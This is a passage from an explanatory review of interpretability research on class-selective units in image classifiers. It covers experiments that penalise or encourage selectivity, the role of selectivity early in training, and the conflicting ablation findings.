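| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times lower | about 2 points lower |
| Version of VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5 times lower | 0.5 points lower |
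| Version of VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | about 1 point lower |

Encouraging selectivity was much more harmful. Even the weakest encouragement reduced ResNet18's accuracy, and the strongest reduced it to about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for classifying images well, and that the amount of selectivity networks normally learn can limit their performance.

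A network might remain selective despite the penalty, because a combination of units can be selective even when each unit barely is. Suppose one unit has an activity of 10 on cats and 9 on dogs, and another has 9 on cats and 10 on dogs. With only these two classes, each unit has an index of 1/19, or about 0.05. But subtracting the second unit's activity from the first's gives +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, so the pair distinguishes the classes perfectly.

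To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos compared the networks' internal activity using a measure that ignores rotations, and found that the penalized networks differed from ordinary ones by more than a rotation. They also searched each layer for the combinations of units with the highest possible class selectivity. The stronger the penalty, the lower this maximum was on average, but it stayed about the same in the last two convolutional layers. The penalty therefore reduced selectivity in much of the network, but late layers may have kept class information in combinations of units.

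### Whether a network uses what it didn't need to learn

These results show that a classifier can do well with much less class selectivity, but an ordinary classifier may still use the selective units it has.

Two networks could recognize youth hostels equally well, one by relying on a single bed unit and the other by spreading the same information over 50 units. The second network shows that the task doesn't require a bed unit, but removing the bed unit from the first would still make it misclassify many youth hostels. The penalty changes weights throughout a network during training, so it produces a different network rather than the original with its selective units removed.

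Leavitt and Morcos are right that ablation can't show whether networks need to learn selectivity, but their own method can't show what a selective unit does in a network that already has one.

The size of the reduction in selectivity also matters. With an average index of 0.22, a substantial minority of units could still be highly selective. For example, a quarter of them could have an index of 0.85 if the rest were close to zero. ResNet20 provides stronger evidence that a network can perform almost as well with almost no highly class-selective units. Its average index fell to about 0.01, so at most about 1% of its units could have an index of 0.9, if every layer counts equally. Its accuracy fell by about 2 points.

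But the penalty applied only to selectivity for classes. A unit that responds to wheels in many kinds of vehicle can have a much lower selectivity index than one that responds only to ambulances, so penalized networks could still contain units for shared features. Researchers could test this by measuring how well the networks' units match concepts, then removing the units that match. Leavitt and Morcos note that they studied only convolutional networks trained to classify images, so we can't infer from their results whether an image generator can work without tree units or a language model without sentiment units.

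Selectivity might also affect more than accuracy on ordinary test images. Ranadive and colleagues describe a follow-up by the same pair, in which encouraging class selectivity made networks more resistant to adversarial attacks, while discouraging it made them more resistant to naturally occurring distortions. If so, two networks with the same test accuracy can differ in robustness depending on how selective their units are.

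### Selectivity in early training

Ranadive and colleagues used the same kind of penalty to test when during training selectivity matters. They applied a strong penalty (α = −20) to the early and middle parts of a 50-layer ResNet, either from the beginning of training or from epoch 5, after the early peak in selectivity.

The networks penalized from the beginning ended up clearly less accurate than ordinary networks, while those penalized from epoch 5 did almost as well. In further runs, starting the penalty after one epoch did little harm, which narrowed the sensitive period to the first pass through the training data. With a weak penalty (α = −1), all the networks performed similarly, which is consistent with the small losses in accuracy that Leavitt and Morcos found for mild penalties.

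Ranadive and colleagues suggest that early in training, when the network is still close to linear, all of its layers learn crude class-selective features together. Skip connections could carry these features from early layers to late ones. In support of this, they found that the activity of early and late layers was much more similar in the first few epochs than afterwards. Their explanation is tentative, and they say they don't know how early selectivity helps training.

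A strong penalty on selectivity at the very start of training may also disrupt learning for reasons unrelated to selectivity. Strongly encouraging selectivity during the first four epochs was harmful too, which fits the researchers' view that networks learn roughly the right amount of it but could also reflect a general disruption. When the researchers switched off the early penalty after a few epochs, the networks slowly recovered over more than 20 further epochs, so the early peak in selectivity isn't strictly necessary. A helpful control would be a different penalty that disrupts the first epoch equally without affecting selectivity.

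These results make it harder to treat class selectivity as a useless by-product. They also support the idea that many selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network are left over from the start of training. Ranadive and colleagues never applied the main penalty to the last part of the network, where selectivity stays high, so their experiments can't show whether the network needs it there.

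### What remains in dispute

Some results conflict even when researchers measure the same kind of damage. Morcos and colleagues found no relationship between class selectivity and overall damage in late layers. Kanda and colleagues found a negative relationship in the first fully connected layer, while Amjad and colleagues found a positive one within many layers when they removed units cumulatively. Ranadive and colleagues also found more damage from removing selective channels in the last part of their ResNet. Averaging over classes can't explain the disagreement, because all four studies measured overall performance. Whether units were removed singly or in groups probably explains some of it, and batch normalization and differences in architecture may explain more, but no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

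A useful experiment would compare selective and unselective units from the same layer of one network, matched for average activity. An experimenter could choose the units using one set of images, remove them both singly and in groups, and measure how much performance on each class drops on another set. This would separate the effect of selectivity from those of depth, activity and redundancy, which most of these studies don't do.

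Researchers also disagree about how much selective units can explain. In a position paper, Leavitt and Morcos criticize the assumptions that a single unit is responsible for a distinct part of a network's behavior and that it is representative of how the whole network works. The bed unit, the number units in the LSTM and the neuron for state capitals are good evidence that the first assumption is sometimes true. They provide little evidence about the second, because researchers usually publish the units with the clearest roles. To test it, researchers would have to sample units at random and measure how many have a role that anyone can describe, and how much of the network's performance those units account for.
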